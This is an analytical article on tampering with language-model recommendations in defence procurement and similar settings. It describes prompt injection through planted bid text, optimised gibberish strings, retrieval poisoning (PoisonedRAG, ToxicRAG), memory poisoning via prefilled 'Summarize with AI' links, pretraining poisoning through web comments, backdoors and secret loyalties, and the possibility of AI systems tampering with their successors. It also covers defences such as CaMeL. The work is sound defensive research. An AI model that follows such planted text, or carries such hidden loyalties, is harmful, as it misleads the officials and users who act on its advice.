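# Tampering with Language Model Recommendations in Security-Sensitive Settings

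## What it means to tamper with a model's recommendations

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how writing continues. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. People now ask these models for advice as well as facts. A recommendation is a model output that ranks options or advises a choice, and that a person or another system may act on. Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised change to a model, its data, its instructions or its inputs, intended to alter its outputs.

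An attacker who tampers with a recommendation does not have to persuade the decision-maker. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, contrasts such tampering with propaganda, which works only on people who see it. The user of a compromised model may never see the planted material, only an answer influenced by it.

In a hypothetical case, a defence agency must choose one of four suppliers, A, B, C and D, for field communications equipment. Staff give the bids to a language model assistant, which ranks them and gives reasons. An attacker wants D to win. Parts of this procurement process already exist. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* says OpenAI intends its model on GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's portal for commercial AI, to be used for tasks that include drafting and reviewing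 procurement and contracting materials. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, a profile of the department's chief digital and AI officer, new contracting methods and online marketplaces have cut the time for choosing a vendor from months to days, and the department is piloting AI to draft routine contract language. Neither article describes a model that picks the winner.

### How a model arrives at a recommendation

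Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The developer gathers text, mostly from the public web, and training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts that text well. Press releases, trade journalism and forum complaints about the four suppliers can all have some effect on the weights. Fine-tuning comes later and uses smaller, chosen datasets to shape how the model behaves, such as whether it will give a ranking and what it treats as a good reason.

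The agency or a contractor then installs the finished model in an application and writes system instructions, a standing text that the model reads before every conversation. An instruction might be to give security of supply more weight than price. When the procurement officer types a question, the application fetches documents from the agency's files or the web and gives them to the model as context, a step called retrieval. It may also add memory, which consists of notes kept from earlier conversations. The model uses all of this text and the officer's question to write its ranking, a word or so at a time.

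A model receives instructions and evidence in the same form and can mistake one for the other. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction. The text could be as short as one sentence in D's own brochure.

GenAI.mil has most of these parts. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) describes file uploads, retrieval from documents that users supply, web search and persistent chat histories. In June 2026, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) announced that it would move a search tool covering more than 50,000 defence policy documents onto the portal.

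Different people can tamper with the recommendations at each step. In the table below, an outsider has no privileged access, a vendor sells or hosts the model, its data, or the software around it, and an insider works for the developer or the agency.

| Step | Outsider | Vendor | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Publishes text where developers are likely to collect it | Sells a contaminated dataset | Adds material or weakens the filters |
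| Fine-tuning | Sends misleading user feedback, if the developer trains on it | Supplies slanted examples or ratings | Edits the examples directly |
| Finished weights | Uploads a doctored model to a public repository | Delivers an altered model | Swaps the approved file for another |
| System instructions | Has little direct reach | Ships a slanted default | Rewrites them |
| Retrieved documents | Plants text on a web page or in a bid | Corrupts a document feed or search index | Adds or edits files in the agency's store |
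| Memory | Plants text that leads the assistant to save a false note | Changes what the software stores | Writes the false note |
| User's question | Supplies wording that the officer pastes in | Alters the question in transit | Frames the question to suit D |

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes the first two rows as the main danger. Both are forms of data poisoning, which means planting material in training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. An outsider can poison pretraining data without breaking into anything, but cannot control whether the text survives the developer's filters, enters the training run or has the intended effect. Fine-tuning data mostly comes from private sources, so an attacker there usually needs an insider, but the insider can study the filters and write material to pass them. A common measure of the effort is the poison rate, the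 share of the training data that the attacker supplied. For example, a thousand planted documents among ten million make a poison rate of 0.01%.

Hershkovitz also uses the term data poisoning for tampering with retrieved documents. Limiting it to training data separates two problems with different remedies, since an agency can delete a bad file from its document store but has to repair or replace a model that has learned from one. Retrieval also gives an outsider a much more direct way to influence a model's recommendations. Answers on GenAI.mil draw by default on stored Google search results, and BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members feared this could corrupt the integrity of the system's data. Their fear is not evidence of an attack. In the supplier case, the outsider's influence is even more direct because D writes one of the documents that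 the model must read.

A ranking with D on top could come from any row of the table, or from none. To find out which, an investigator needs provenance, a checkable record of where data or a model came from and how it changed.

### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

Information security distinguishes three properties that an attacker can damage. Confidentiality means that information is kept from people who should not have it, and someone who copies the four bids breaches it. Availability means that a system runs when its users need it, and an attacker can damage it by flooding the assistant with traffic until it goes down. Integrity means that a system and its data are free of unauthorised change. If somebody alters a file so that the assistant moves D from third place to first, but the assistant stays online and leaks nothing, it has lost only its integrity, and the agency may not notice.

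Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets less attention than availability or confidentiality. Companies lose revenue during outages, so they have a financial incentive to maintain availability. For confidentiality, the research organisation RAND has at least published a framework for protecting model weights from theft. Banerjee and Aarne find no equivalent for integrity.

Attacks on a model can be divided into sabotage, which makes the model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The attacker in the supplier case might want any of four results, only one of which is sabotage.

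In the simplest form of tampering, the assistant always favours D over other radio manufacturers. Banerjee and Aarne consider a constant slant the least worrying kind of subversion, because it shows up everywhere and evaluators can find it by asking repeatedly. But they have a political slant in mind, and evaluators know which political topics to try. Evaluators are much less likely to have a standing test for a preference between radio manufacturers.

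The assistant might also favour D only under a condition, such as when a tender mentions arctic operations. This conditional behaviour is called a backdoor if it was trained into the model, and the word, phrase, topic or situation that activates it is called the trigger. The assistant will seem fair to a tester who never mentions the arctic. An attacker can also get a conditional effect without a backdoor, by planting a web page that the assistant retrieves only for arctic questions.

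Third, the model may disparage one of D's rivals. If it reports doubts about B's deliveries, D moves up, and a reviewer who searches the answer for praise of D will find none.

Finally, the attacker might settle for rankings so vague or contradictory that staff go back to an older procedure that involves friends of D. Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to catch sabotage fairly easily through performance monitoring and general capability tests. That holds for a model that has become worse in general, but one that has become worse only at comparing radio bids could pass such tests.

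A secret loyalty is a model's trained-in disposition to covertly favour a particular person or organisation, called its principal. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the phrase "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme for their principal across many situations, without needing a trigger, and adapt to avoid discovery. They judge that current models lack the awareness and agency for this but may soon acquire both. A model can favour D in close calls without that awareness or agency.

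Researchers usually measure the strength of an attack by its attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended output appears. For recommendations, this rate should be compared with how often an untampered assistant would give the same output. If a tampered assistant puts D first in 70 of 100 trials, the attack success rate is 70%. But if an untampered assistant would have put D first in 40 of those trials on the merits, the tampering accounts for only 30 percentage points. In a black-box audit, the auditor tests the model only through its outputs. A white-box audit also gives the auditor access to the model's weights and internal activity.

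### Errors and open policies

Models give bad advice even without an attacker. They misread tables, and they hallucinate, which means they state false things fluently. If the assistant ranks D first, it may have misread a delivery schedule, which is an error, or relied on a false schedule that somebody planted, which is tampering. The officer may see the same paragraph in both cases. A consistent lean toward D doesn't prove tampering, because honest errors can also lean one way, for example if D has more press coverage than its rivals. Tampering differs from error in that somebody intended it, and the output alone is rarely enough to establish intent.

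Developers also openly restrict or shape what their models do. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted on contract terms against using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for every purpose it considers lawful. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that a California federal court struck down a related government action in August 2026, that an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label on 25 September, and that Anthropic sought a rehearing on 13 October. Neither account mentions a hidden change to the model. Because the Pentagon knew the terms, it could object to them and turn to other vendors, which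 a customer can't do in response to a preference it doesn't know about.

The word "unauthorised" is hard to apply when the person who tampers with the model runs the company. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives of AI companies, who can override security controls and pass off unusual access as legitimate business. A chief executive who had the model trained to favour D might not break any company rule. Banerjee and Aarne's definition of integrity still covers this case because it excludes changes that are "secret or unauthorized", so a secret change counts even if the company's rules allow it. The change is also unauthorised from the point of view of the agency that relies on the ranking, which never agreed to it.

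### Security-sensitive settings and how far they use models

A setting is security-sensitive when a capable adversary has reason to interfere, errors have serious consequences, and users often don't find out quickly whether the advice was right. A programmer who accepts faulty code will often see a test fail the same day, but an agency that buys D's radios may learn their weakness only when an enemy jams them years later, and it will never see how B's would have performed.

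*On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) argues that even a model that only summarises reports could do catastrophic harm in an armed conflict if a false summary reaches senior commanders. Time pressure adds to the risk. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Perry, a US Air Force officer, notes that some military decisions must be made in minutes or seconds, and that a model's reasoning is opaque to the person who must rely on it.

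Two years ago the armed forces were still cautious. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* describes a Pentagon task force looking for low-risk uses and an October 2023 Space Force ban on generative tools. Yet thousands of intelligence analysts were already using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises open sources. Banerjee and Aarne cite figures showing that the potential value of Defense Department AI contracts rose from $269 million in August 2022 to $4.3 billion a year later.

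Use has since spread quickly. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said it had 80,000 AI users when GenAI.mil opened in December 2025. In June, he claimed 1.5 million daily users out of 3.5 million staff (DefenseScoop, 2026). The word "daily" is doubtful, because eleven days later CDAO counted just over 1.6 million people who had ever used the portal. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives an official's count for September.

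These figures count users, and much of what they do is routine. Vincent mentions travel forms, and BGR mentions memos and slide decks. In a paper that the Air Force's university press accepted in May 2025, Perry saw models moving from finding facts towards giving advice. He describes them generating alternative courses of action, helping staff compare these in decision matrices, and supporting choices about weapons procurement. The published counts do not show how many of the two million use GenAI.mil in this way.

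Palantir's command platform, the Maven Smart System, comes closer to recommendation in the strict sense. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes a component that proposes which weapons to assign to which target, and quotes an official as saying that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. A Pentagon official credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or about 340 a day. This shows how fast an armed force will act on machine advice, but Maven detects targets with image recognition, so findings about language models do not automatically apply to it.

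Civilian agencies are also using more AI, though the counts are rough. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 uses of AI at 56 US agencies, 105% more than in 2024. Brookings, a think tank, puts the rise at 69%, evidently because it uses a higher 2024 baseline, and warns that agencies report on themselves and are sometimes unsure what to report. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses had been deployed or piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week.

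Oversight has grown more slowly. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) summarises an October report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April. The plan covers more than defence against tampering, but the vacancies leave fewer staff to check models for it.

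### Who would tamper, and by what route

Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely to attack a leading model. A state can pay for long operations, exploit software flaws that nobody else knows about, and recruit the developer's employees. It might want D to win because it controls D or knows how to listen in on D's radios. Fear of exposure and retaliation holds it back. Hershkovitz adds that a state can poison a model in advance and leave the poison dormant until a crisis.

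Insiders already have legitimate access and know where monitoring is weak, while a state has to work for both. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers, since prison is a real deterrent. They point to executives and also to junior engineers, who handle training data and weights every day and attract less notice. An insider at the agency needs even less, because editing a file in the document store takes no knowledge of machine learning.

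Groups with little money or skill have to work from outside. Banerjee and Aarne expect terrorist organisations to try crude poisoning of public datasets, with a lower chance of success than a state. Hershkovitz puts more emphasis on how little an attacker may need to do, since it may be enough to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it. Banerjee and Aarne report a case that supports him, in which a single security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, put a backdoor into the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 through text in public code repositories. They also list AI systems as potential attackers, because these might one day tamper with the training of their successors.

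The two works differ most on commercial attackers. Hershkovitz counts corporate competitors and cybercriminals among those who could plausibly gain access. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated groups off their list of main threats, because compromising a model takes great skill and pays worse than ransomware or theft. They consider it impractical for a trader to bias models towards certain shares, because nobody can predict how much the models would affect actual trades, the trader must buy at the right moment, and regulators watch for unusual market activity.

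Their rating concerns the model itself and seems reasonable there, but it applies poorly to the supplier case. A company bidding for a large contract needs to influence only one decision, on a date it knows, and has no trading position to time or hide. It can also change what the assistant reads instead of changing the weights, by planting text on a web page, in its own bid, or in the notes the assistant keeps between conversations, as commercial memory poisoning does.

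## Manipulating what the model reads when it answers

A bidder can influence the ranking by planting text in its brochure or on its website, because the model reads that text together with its instructions. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, describe how product recommendation software usually joins the system instructions, the retrieved product information and the user's question into a single sequence of text, which the model continues.

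Markers in the sequence show where each part begins, and developers train models to give more weight to system and user instructions than to instructions in a retrieved page. Models only tend to follow this priority, and unfamiliar wording can override it. Database software has a firmer defence because a programmer can send it commands and data separately, and it will never run the data as a command, whereas a language model receives both through one channel. The company that supplies the assistant can also use this channel from inside the product, by writing hidden system instructions.

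Better training makes the mistake rarer, but some cases are ambiguous even to a careful reader. The agency's tender document contains many legitimate instructions that the officer wants the assistant to follow, such as a rule excluding any radio with a range under 30 kilometres. A sentence in D's brochure advising evaluators to put battery life first is also phrased as an instruction. To treat the two correctly, the model has to work out who wrote each sentence and what that person has the authority to decide, and the text may not show this.

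### Instructions hidden in a document

When the officer uploads the four bids, the model's input includes an instruction in D's brochure to rank D first. If the model treats that instruction as part of the officer's request, it ranks D higher, even though the officer has done nothing unusual.

Kumar and Lakkaraju showed that the planted text does not have to make sense to a human. They gave Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, a catalogue of ten fictitious coffee machines and a request for an affordable one. The model almost never recommended one of the machines, the $199 ColdBrew Master. They then added apparently meaningless text to its catalogue entry. An algorithm had generated this text by starting with placeholder characters and repeatedly swapping in fragments that made the model more likely to begin its list with the ColdBrew Master.

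After 100 rounds of swapping, the machine went from absent to first in the ranking. In a sample answer, the model also gave a reason and called the $199 machine relatively inexpensive, although the catalogue contained a $29 coffee press. An officer checking whether the assistant gave reasons for its ranking would therefore find some.

At first, the strings were unreliable when the order of the products changed. When Kumar and Lakkaraju ran the model 200 times with the products in random order, the string raised the ColdBrew Master's rank in only about 40% of the runs and made no difference in most of the others. They also tested a string for an $89 machine that usually came second. With the order shuffled, that string lowered the machine's rank about as often as it raised it. Both strings became much more reliable when the algorithm that built them also shuffled the products during the process.

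This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Llama-2 is several generations old, and the algorithm needed access to the model's weights. Kumar and Lakkaraju cited earlier evidence that similar strings carry over to closed models, but did not test this. They also assumed that the software would retrieve the doctored entry. That assumption may fail for an ordinary seller, but it holds for D because the assistant has to read every bid.

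More recent work on medical advice used ordinary language and newer models. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) used 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient asks a chatbot for treatment. The researchers ran each scenario on three small commercial models, three times with an injection and three times without, for a total of 216 dialogues. The injection entered at the patient's third message, and the researchers counted it as a success if the model's next recommendation was unsafe.

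The injection succeeded in 102 of 108 dialogues, or 94.4%. The models gave unsafe recommendations in 3.7% of the control dialogues, so the injection accounts for about 91 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the unsafe recommendation in every injected dialogue, while Claude 3 Haiku resisted in 6 of 36. The bad advice persisted two turns later, after a question about safety, in 69.4% of the injected dialogues. The breakdown by severity is less reliable, because the study lists five extremely harmful scenarios, which should make 45 injected dialogues, but gives results for 36.

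Lee and colleagues then tested three flagship models of October 2025 on their most dangerous scenario. A pregnant woman with nausea asks for treatment, and the injection promotes thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four. None recommended it without the injection. Five attempts per model are too few for a precise rate, and developers have released newer models since, but the result shows that the vulnerability was not limited to cheap models.

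These rates don't apply directly to a doctored brochure, because Lee and colleagues put the injection in the patient's own message, imitating malicious browser code that changes what the user types. Nothing distinguished the injected text from the user's own words. Text in an uploaded file arrives in a part of the input that the developer may have trained the model to distrust. The study is therefore better evidence of what a model will recommend once it has accepted planted text than of whether it will accept text planted in a file.

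Some of that text gave the models false evidence as well as instructions. For the milder scenarios, Lee and colleagues used the patient's details to make red ginseng or an opioid seem suitable. For most of the extremely harmful ones, they invented meta-analyses and clinical guidelines and attributed them to reputable sources. An attacker who can get fabricated evidence into the text an assistant reads may not need to include an instruction.

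### False documents that retrieval finds

To plant such evidence on the web or in a large document store, the attacker has to get the software to choose it. The component that chooses is the retriever. It converts the question and every document into vectors, which are long lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. It then gives each document T a score against the question Q:

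S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the programs that produce the vectors, and Sim measures how similar two vectors are. The system's builder chooses a small number *k*, and the model receives the *k* documents with the highest scores. Engineers call the whole process retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions for a false document to work. It must score high enough to be among the *k* documents retrieved, and it must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict, since a document that only repeated the question would score very well but would not contain the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each document in two parts, one to meet each condition. According to *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defending retrieval systems, the first part can just repeat the question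 if the attacker knows nothing about the retriever.

In this version of the experiment, the attacker could not read the database or query the retriever or the model. Zou and colleagues added five false texts per target question to a database of 2,681,468 genuine ones, and got the answer they wanted for 97% of their target questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. The size of the database gave little protection because a false text competes only with the few genuine texts that closely match the question. A peer-reviewed version of the work appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

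An attacker may not be able to place five texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that most earlier attacks assume the attacker can outnumber the texts containing the correct answer, which is often unrealistic, and presents an attack that uses one text. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses one text, which can be persuasive on its own because it acknowledges the previously accepted answer, reports invented events that have supposedly overturned it, and credits the new answer to supposed authorities. A model given this text alongside several older documents may then treat it as the most up to date.

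Lu and colleagues tested the attack on four models, using 100 questions from each of three datasets. It succeeded 61% to 91% of the time, depending on the dataset and model. In the supplier case, a similar document might correctly state that B's radios passed their field trials and then describe a recall that never happened. A filter that looks for instructions would miss it because it would contain none.

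Success rates are likely to be lower outside the laboratory. Lu and colleagues searched only a sample of each document collection, which probably left their false document with fewer competitors. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and 7 defences on five standard question sets and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks did well on the standard sets and much worse on the expanded ones, though they still sometimes succeeded. More elaborate systems, including ones that retrieve in several rounds or hold long conversations, were also susceptible.

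Most of these experiments also use short factual questions with one right answer, whereas a supplier ranking draws on many facts. One false fact may have no effect if A is far ahead, but if B and D are close, a single doubt about B's deliveries could change their order. The model has also probably learned the answers to many general-knowledge questions in training, so it can check a false document against them. It is much less likely to have learned anything about B's delivery record.

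Defenders can try to remove false documents before the model reads them. Zou and colleagues tried rewording the user's question and looking for text with unusual statistical patterns, and found neither sufficient. Looking for unusual patterns should work better against gibberish, like the text that promoted the coffee machine, than against fluent prose. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) identifies a property that distinguishes PoisonedRAG texts from clean ones and uses it to filter them out. The paper reports that the filtered system performed almost as well as a system that was not attacked. But the filter was built against a known attack, and an attacker who writes differently may not leave the same traces.

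### Entries planted in an assistant's memory

A planted document affects an answer only when the software retrieves it, but an entry in an assistant's memory can affect every later conversation, including ones unrelated to the page the entry came from. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were already trying to create such entries for marketing, and called the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

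The companies used links that carry a prewritten prompt. Most major assistants support these links, and clicking one opens the assistant with the text already in the input box. A company would put a button labelled "Summarize with AI" on a blog post. When a reader clicked it, the assistant received a request to summarise the post and then to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Some prompts also included whole paragraphs of advertising copy for the assistant to remember.

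When a reader clicks the button, the company's words go to the assistant as the reader's own message. If the assistant obeys, it saves a note that looks like the reader's own preference, and the software adds that note to later conversations. The note stays even if the company removes the button. A procurement officer who clicks the button for a summary of an article about radio standards in March could receive a slanted ranking in June.

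Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days. They found 50 unique prompts (over 50, according to the report's summary) from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that let website owners add the buttons easily. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, wrongly reports the 50 prompts as more than 50 companies.

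The study recorded attempts but does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved a note, or whether any recommendation changed as a result. Microsoft did show an assistant storing a fictional website as a trusted source after a click, so the first half of the attack can work. Its example of the second half, in which a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider because of a planted note, is hypothetical. Microsoft also says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

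We can't tell from the figures how common the practice is either. Microsoft does not state how many links it examined, and a review of email misses buttons that people find while browsing. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells an assistant and the security software it recommends for finding these links. The study does establish that 31 companies considered it worthwhile to tamper with recommendations for ordinary commercial gain, which makes commercial attackers harder to dismiss.

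The remedy is simpler than for a poisoned model. A user can review and delete saved memories, or turn memory off. Security staff can search email and chat logs for links that open an assistant and contain words such as "remember". However, Microsoft notes that instructions hidden in documents and web pages can also write to memory, and a search for suspicious links would miss those. It also warns that an assistant that treats a website as trustworthy may treat comments posted there by strangers the same way, so one company's marketing trick could help an unrelated attacker.

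### The dispute over the Pravda network

Outside the laboratory, the best-known suspected case of retrieval poisoning is the Pravda network, nearly 300 websites that pose as news outlets and spread pro-Kremlin claims. Many researchers suspect that the sites are meant for search engines and chatbots rather than people. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* describes them as prolific and hard to use. The German broadcaster NDR found that the German edition alone had published more than 800,000 articles in three years and took 80% of its material from Telegram channels, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*. The same articles may also enter training data, which is a separate route.

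NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten leading AI tools on claims from a Moscow-based news network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the tools repeated the claims 33% of the time. They concluded that the network was deliberately and successfully getting its propaganda into the material that chatbots retrieve.

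Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on one day in April 2025, using four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, almost all of them from Copilot, and only four of those used the citation to support the falsehood.

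They blame "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. Three of their questions concerned well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had debunked, and none of the answers to these cited a Pravda site. All 34 citations came from answers to narrow questions. They took five of these questions from NewsGuard and wrote five to match obscure Pravda stories. They argue that if the network had corrupted chatbots in general, the citations would have appeared across all types of question. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using wording designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim in order to reject it.

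Their results are good evidence against the idea that the network has broad influence over chatbots. The 5% is not a precise estimate, because 416 answers to 13 questions provide much less information than answers to 416 different questions would. It is also not directly comparable to NewsGuard's 33%, because the two studies used mostly different questions and scored the answers differently.

Information gaps and manipulation are compatible explanations, although the subtitle of the Harvard study presents them as alternatives. A data void explains why a chatbot had nothing better to cite, but not how the false article got there. Whoever invents a story is the first to publish it, so every new fabrication starts out in a void. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people may create some voids on purpose. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard audit, makes a similar argument in *AI and Data Voids*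 (2025), which describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often ordinary users ask questions that lead them into a gap.

Later audits support the view that results depend heavily on the choice of questions. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) deliberately chose topics with little mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers, and repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of them, respectively. NDR asked 30 questions and found Pravda cited in two answers. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard researchers to design a test of 30 questions based on recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots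 did well, but some of the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse.

The choice of model and the definition of failure also affect the result. The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 stories from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. It found that 16.6% of answers used the organisation's material in a way that could spread the propaganda, while 52% rejected the claims, as Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* reports. OpenAI replied that Demos had used a retired model that was never part of the public ChatGPT service. In Lin and Blachez (2026), *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time and Western ones 24%. The difference came mainly from Chinese chatbots that declined to answer, which counts as a failure to debunk even though it doesn't repeat the falsehood.

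Claims about trends need similar care. In *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) reported that Claude had become more vulnerable. Their evidence was that it repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 15% of answers to typical users (three out of 20) and cited Russian state-affiliated media each time, compared with a 4% citation rate in earlier audits. Marc Faddoul of the research group AI Forensics, whom they interviewed, suggested that journalists may have raised the Pravda network's sites in search results by linking to them in their many articles about it.

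The finding about data voids matters most in this dispute for the supplier case. Alyukov and colleagues find it reassuring that a falsehood is likely to appear only when a user asks a very specific question on a poorly covered topic. But procurement officers and intelligence analysts ask such questions as part of their work. Very few independent writers cover the delivery record of a field radio manufacturer, so an attacker trying to influence an answer about it would have little competing material to overcome.

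### Designs that separate instructions from data

Developers usually combine several defences against planted instructions. Microsoft lists filters that block known forms of injection, methods of marking outside content so the model can distinguish it from the user's request, and continuous monitoring. These make attacks fail more often, but each depends on a program detecting hostile text.

Another approach is to assume that a model will sometimes be fooled and to limit what it can do when that happens. In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a design called CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. Suppose the officer asks the assistant to compare the four bids and email the ranking to the evaluation committee. The first model receives only this request. It writes a short program that opens the files, extracts the relevant facts, compares them and sends the result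 to the committee.

The second model reads the bids and returns the facts that the program requests, but it has no access to email or any other tool. Conventional software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source. Before each action, the software checks the labels against rules that people wrote in advance. One rule might forbid sending a bidder's prices to any address from another bidder's file. If D's brochure contains an order to forward the rival bids to D, the order has no effect, because the first model wrote the plan without seeing the brochure and the second cannot send anything.

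The design is awkward for tasks where the plan depends on a document, such as a request to follow the instructions in the committee's latest email. Someone also has to write the rules, and rules that are too strict will block legitimate work.

CaMeL offers much less protection for advice. It controls which actions the assistant takes and where data can go, but the CaMeL paper does not claim that it prevents an attack that only changes the content of a summary. The officer wants a ranking that depends on what the bids contain. If D's brochure falsely says its radio has a range of 60 kilometres, the second model will return that number and the program will use it as planned, so D wins on a false figure even though every step is authorised.

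Careful design can still reduce this risk. The agency could have the second model process each bid separately and fill in a fixed form. Conventional software could then compute the ranking from weights the agency chose. With this design, instructions in D's brochure could not change the weights or what the assistant records about B. It would not stop D from lying about its own radio, or protect against a false article about B that the assistant found on the web.

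Models can readily accept false statements that come without any instruction. A team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave chatbots simulated medical cases that contained invented information. Medical Economics (2025) reports that chatbots without safeguards repeated or elaborated on it in up to 83% of cases. A warning in the prompt made this less frequent but did not eliminate it. One of the researchers says in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that a single misleading phrase can be enough to prompt a confident and entirely wrong answer.

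The apparent source of a falsehood also matters. Science-Based Medicine describes a later study of 20 models, with more than 3.4 million prompts, in which models were far more likely to accept medical misinformation written in a physician's voice. A forged report from a testing laboratory might be similarly effective in the supplier case. An assistant that accepted the forged report would still get a perfect score on a security test that counts only whether it follows planted instructions.

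Defenders can also limit which sources the assistant may use. GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites belonging to known hostile states for chatbots to exclude. Such lists need constant work. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 and then began citing the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK. An agency can also restrict its assistant to approved documents, which would block a false article about B on an unfamiliar website. But the agency can't exclude D's own bid, so someone still has to check the bid's claims against evidence that D did not supply.

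## Poisoning the data a model is first trained on

Restricting the assistant to approved documents controls only what it reads when it answers. The model has already learned from more public text than any developer could check by hand, and an attacker may have planted some of it years before the agency bought the product. Even the experimental models described below learned from as many as 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

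### How public text gets into a training set

Developers usually start from a crawl, a copy of many web pages that a program has collected automatically. Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly publishes crawls, is the source of 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published training set, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Software then extracts the readable text from each page, removes duplicates, and discards pages that are in the wrong language or score poorly for quality. Outsiders can influence the resulting training data because anyone can publish a web page, and many sites let visitors add text to their pages.

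Graf and colleagues estimated how much text could get in through comment sections. They examined 181,857 crawled pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced the real comments with short planted questions and answers, and then ran the copies through Dolma 3's extraction and filtering software. The planted text survived extraction in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of what survived then passed all the filters. Multiplying these gives the chance that planted text reaches the training set from a crawled page picked at random:

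P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3's documents, which is 0.067%. It also counts pages that have no comment section. On pages that do have one, a planted comment had about a 4% chance of getting through.

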